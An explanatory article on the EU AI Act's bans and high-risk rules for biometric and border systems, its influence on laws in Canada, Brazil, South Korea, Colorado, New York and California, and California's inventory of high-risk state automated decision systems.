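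Border officials, by contrast, told The Intercept that they needed faster ways to check the more than 700 million people who enter the EU each year. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, argued for police use after Parliament's vote. *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety* (Jacques, 2023) quotes him saying that a complete ban would "protect known criminals" and endanger innocent people. Porter preferred strict rules and said the public clearly supported controlled use against serious crime.

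Porter was by then chief privacy officer at Corsight, a face recognition company, so he had an interest in the outcome. Public support is also less clear than he suggested. Minkin and Brandner cite a 2020 study in which people split almost evenly on whether police should have live face recognition. He is right that a total ban has a drawback, because live recognition could sometimes find a kidnapped child sooner. Whether that justifies the exceptions depends on how often this would happen and how well courts and regulators would prevent other uses, and neither side offered good figures.

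### What authorities may still do

Besides the practices in the table, the bans in force since 2 February 2025 cover scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, as the American company Clearview AI did. They also cover sorting people by their bodily features to infer certain sensitive traits, such as race or political views. EDRi notes that this ban leaves out gender, health and disability and has an exception for police. The Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

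Lie detectors at borders stayed on the high-risk list. The European Commission's help desk for the Act lists as high-risk both software that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an interview to give the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator", and live face recognition at a border crossing. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview is not high-risk, because it doesn't assess whether the traveller is lying. A tool that uses nationality to rank visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay is also high-risk and normally legal under the Act.

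A lie detector isn't lawful just because it is on the high-risk list. Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers these migration uses only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. A border force would still need the kind of legal basis that the iBorderCtrl partners hoped to encourage, and would have to comply with data protection and human rights law.

If it had that basis, the public might learn little about the system. Fair Trials points out that police don't have to publish details of their high-risk systems in the public database, and the duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them has an exception for law enforcement. Travellers can't use their right to complain if they don't know that software has assessed them.

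The 2026 delay also means the high-risk duties for border lie detectors and for police who search recorded video for faces will not apply until December 2027. EDRi had expected the conditions on searching recordings to apply from about mid-2026.

Governments and EU agencies have continued to develop related tools. *Automating authority*, an April 2025 report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that the agency running the EU's migration databases was building software to profile travellers. The EU's asylum agency was working on a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. According to Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground*, the Czech interior ministry has proposed legalising biometric surveillance at airports, which the digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium sees as an attempt to get around the Act.

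## The EU law as a model for other governments

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a GDPR for AI. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had changed how companies handle personal data far outside Europe, and many governments had copied parts of it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of spread the "Brussels effect". While the AI Act was still a draft, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of it would spread too.

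### How EU rules travel

EU rules can reach other countries through companies, even if no other government acts. Suppose the 20-person company with the hiring tool sells it in both Germany and Brazil. To sell it in Germany, the company has to check the training data, and test and document the tool. It could keep a cheaper version for Brazil, but would then have to maintain two products. If that costs more than selling the German version in both countries, Brazilian job applicants get the European safeguards too.

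Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions that make this more likely:

- The EU market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. They put its share of world spending on AI at 5–20%.
- The EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise they would change nothing abroad.
- EU regulators have the expertise and the will to enforce the rules.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less capable.
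- Separate versions cost more than a single compliant one.

Whether the last condition holds depends heavily on the requirement. Training data comes early in development, so a company that wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version may have to build and maintain them separately from then on. But a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is a small interface change that a company can easily leave out in other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the rules on data, risk management and accuracy to be more likely to spread abroad than the rule on chatbot notices. They also expected the rules to spread more for medical devices and hiring tools than for credit scoring or government systems, which are more often specific to one country.

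Legislatures can also copy the law. They may think it is good, or the EU may promote it through international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for similar rules at home so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU can also make similar rules a condition of trade. Siegmann and Anderljung thought voluntary copying would matter most, because the EU was regulating early. They expected the requirements for high-risk systems to be influential abroad, but were unsure whether other governments would copy the list in Annex III.

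They also warned that a similar law elsewhere doesn't prove a Brussels effect. Two governments worried about biased hiring software might pass similar laws independently, so proving the effect requires evidence that the EU's actions made a difference.

Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the AI Act will influence other countries' laws as much as the GDPR did. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the EU hasn't found adequate, which gives other governments a strong reason to adopt similar rules, but the AI Act has no such mechanism. European countries also had data protection laws for decades before the GDPR, some since the 1970s, while the EU wrote the AI Act in three years with no earlier directive to build support. Kaminski and Selbst add that other organisations published AI standards before the EU's standards bodies did, so the EU may import American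 and Chinese preferences through technical standards as easily as it exports its own.

### The American debate

In November 2021 New York City's council passed the first US law requiring tests of the algorithms that employers use for hiring and promotion. The law required employers to have outsiders check the algorithms for bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and to tell applicants in the city when AI played a critical role in the decision. Tech Newsday's *Movement to Hold AI Accountable Gains Ground* (2021) summarises an article about the law from Ars Technica, a sister site of WIRED, but doesn't name the author, so the article can't safely be attributed to Johnson.

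The New York law is stricter than the AI Act on outside checks, since the AI Act lets the maker of a hiring tool do its own conformity assessment. But the New York law covers far less and has nothing comparable to the EU's requirements on documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing firm, gave a reason for making audits compulsory. She had lost potential clients because they preferred not to know how their AI might be harming people, which allowed them to deny responsibility.

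Members of Congress were also drafting a bill that would make companies assess automated decisions in areas such as health care, housing and employment, and report the results to the Federal Trade Commission. These areas overlap with Annex III, but Tech Newsday's summary doesn't mention the EU.

Johnson's October 2022 article covered the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a blueprint with five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and the option of a human alternative. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, Johnson argued that the blueprint would change how people use algorithms only if it influenced what government agencies bought, or helped parents, workers and others ask hard questions. It had no power over the large technology companies, which he thought had the most influence over how AI is used.

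These passages don't compare the blueprint with the EU's draft either. Scholars did so soon afterwards, citing Johnson's article for the word "toothless". They pointed out that the EU planned to ban some uses and regulate others, while the blueprint prohibited nothing. They agreed with Johnson that companies were unlikely to change much without legislation.

By May 2023, ChatGPT had made senators from both parties more willing to regulate AI. In WIRED's unattributed report on that month's hearing about a new AI agency, the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank behind the €31 billion estimate, argued that a single agency for all AI made as little sense as one for all human decisions. Its analyst Hodan Omaar preferred to update existing laws and let existing agencies enforce them, and noted that Congress hadn't even passed a general privacy law.

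The published extract of that report doesn't mention the EU, although the AI Act offered a useful comparison. The Act does not put all enforcement in one agency. Finland, for example, planned to divide the work among ten existing authorities, according to Kaminski and Selbst. A country can therefore have several regulators enforce one AI law, though the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

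### What happened to the laws that resembled it

Canada, Brazil, South Korea and the US state of Colorado worked on laws with something like the EU's high-risk category. By December 2026, only South Korea's was in force.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the definition to later regulations. After criticism, the government proposed a list of uses that included employment decisions, which brought the bill closer to Annex III of the EU law. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

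Brazil's bill has survived but stalled. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the rapporteur for an earlier proposal in the lower house named the EU's efforts as its main inspiration. That proposal still differed a great deal from the AI Act, since it created no new AI regulator and left most rules to individual sectors.

The Brazilian Senate passed a different bill in December 2024, which would ban some uses of AI and set stricter rules for a list of high-risk ones. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote there until he could reach an understanding with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. The bill was still in the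 lower house in early November. By then it was also part of a copyright dispute, because it would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU and Colorado laws. The act requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, a category that covers areas such as health care and nuclear safety. It also sets transparency rules for generative AI and safety requirements for the most advanced models. The EU passed its law first but is applying it in stages, so South Korea was the first to have a comprehensive law fully in force.

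The Korean law is much more lenient on companies than the AI Act. Failing to label AI-generated content can cost up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaking its transparency rules is hundreds of times larger. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says South Korea is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Start-ups have nonetheless complained that the law is vague.

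Colorado came closest to the EU's approach among US states, then abandoned much of it. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, assess their impact and run a risk management programme. Kaminski and Selbst note that the law technically passed before the AI Act, but the EU's draft had been public for three years, so it could still have influenced Colorado.

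Colorado's first AI law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which had passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

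The new law keeps some requirements but drops the high-risk label, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. From 1 January 2027, unless the legal challenge delays the law, the maker of a hiring tool must give employers documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and limits. Employers must tell applicants about the tool and, within 30 days, explain its role to those they reject. Rejected applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

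Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's requirements to be more influential than its list of high-risk uses. The opposite happened in Colorado, where the new law kept the sensitive areas but dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk management. Still, it gives rejected applicants a more direct remedy than the AI Act, which offers an explanation of some decisions, though not a right to have a person reconsider them.

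Colorado lawmakers may have scaled back their AI law partly because the EU was retreating from its own. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client note, lists the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its rules among the signs of concern about overregulation that led to the change, alongside the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The agreement is unlikely to have directly affected the Colorado bill, which sponsors introduced on 1 May. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay could have had more influence.

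The prediction about companies can't be tested yet. The EU's high-risk duties for hiring tools don't start until December 2027, so no company has yet had to choose between selling one compliant version everywhere and making a separate version for the EU.

### Laws aimed at the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models rather than to a list of sensitive uses. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish how they manage severe risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The small company with the hiring tool has no duties under either law.

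Both laws are closer to the EU's rules for general-purpose models than to its high-risk category. California defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Kaminski and Selbst cite a May 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, in which about 20 models exceeded the EU's threshold and only one exceeded California's.

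### Should other countries copy the EU?

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue against treating the EU's rules as a model for other democracies. They think the EU mainly wants to manage risk and keep a union of very different states stable, and uses the language of rights to justify this. Rules that grew out of Europe's particular history may not suit a country with different institutions. Mei and Sag are disputing the view of many scholars, most prominently Bradford, that the rules are an effort to protect fundamental rights, which implies that a country that cares about rights should adopt something similar.

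The structure of the AI Act gives them some support, since it takes its main mechanisms from product safety law and gives individuals few remedies. But if checking training data makes a hiring tool fairer in Germany, it could do the same in Brazil, whatever the EU's motives were. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that every government that regulates risky AI has to decide what those systems must do, and that incompatible rules create barriers to trade. Both are practical reasons to borrow from the EU, whether or not its values are better.

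Mei and Sag accept that some EU rules may be worth borrowing and don't claim that the American approach is better. They argue only that supporters should show that the rules work. That is hard to dispute, but nobody can show this yet for the high-risk requirements, because they haven't started to apply.

### California's search for high-risk systems

Johnson returned to the meaning of "high-risk" after he moved to CalMatters. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report each year on high-risk automated systems. It defines these as systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Johnson reported in CalMatters (2025) that nearly 200 state bodies had answered the first survey and that none had reported a high-risk system.

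He found this hard to reconcile with the tools the state was known to use. The corrections department scored prisoners with COMPAS, which earlier reporting had described as racially biased. In late 2020 the employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's algorithms under a similar definition would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state's chief technology officer told Johnson that agencies interpreted the law themselves and that his department knew only what they reported.

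Johnson made the comparison with Europe himself. He wrote that democratic countries were still debating which AI deserves the "high-risk" label, and cited the AI Act's treatment of education, employment and public benefits as an example.

A year later, in June 2026, Johnson reported in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the state now acknowledged using six high-risk systems. They included COMPAS and the unemployment fraud software, as well as tools that California State University uses to supervise remote exams and detect AI-written assignments. Some had been in use for years. The technology department had found the six systems by meeting with agencies and questioning their answers, so the change came largely from closer checking.

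The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) shows how much the "high-risk" label still depends on interpretation. Six more agencies reported high-risk systems but later decided that theirs didn't meet the definition. One of the department's follow-up questions was whether staff acted on a system's output immediately or used it in a wider review. The EU's exemption in Article 6(3) raises a similar problem. It also depends on how much a system influences a decision, and the party responsible for the system judges that first.

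The inventory also includes details that would otherwise be hard to find. Another corrections tool scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending, and a score of 5 bars them from certain community re-entry programmes. The department can't change the score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. California State University tested a custom chatbot that helped identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, then discontinued it.

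Johnson pointed out that the law excludes the courts and the University of California, and that the inventory doesn't cover the state's generative AI pilot projects. His 2025 article noted that local governments and school districts don't have to report either, although some use AI for policing and grading schoolwork. CalMatters has begun compiling its own inventory, which will include local agencies.
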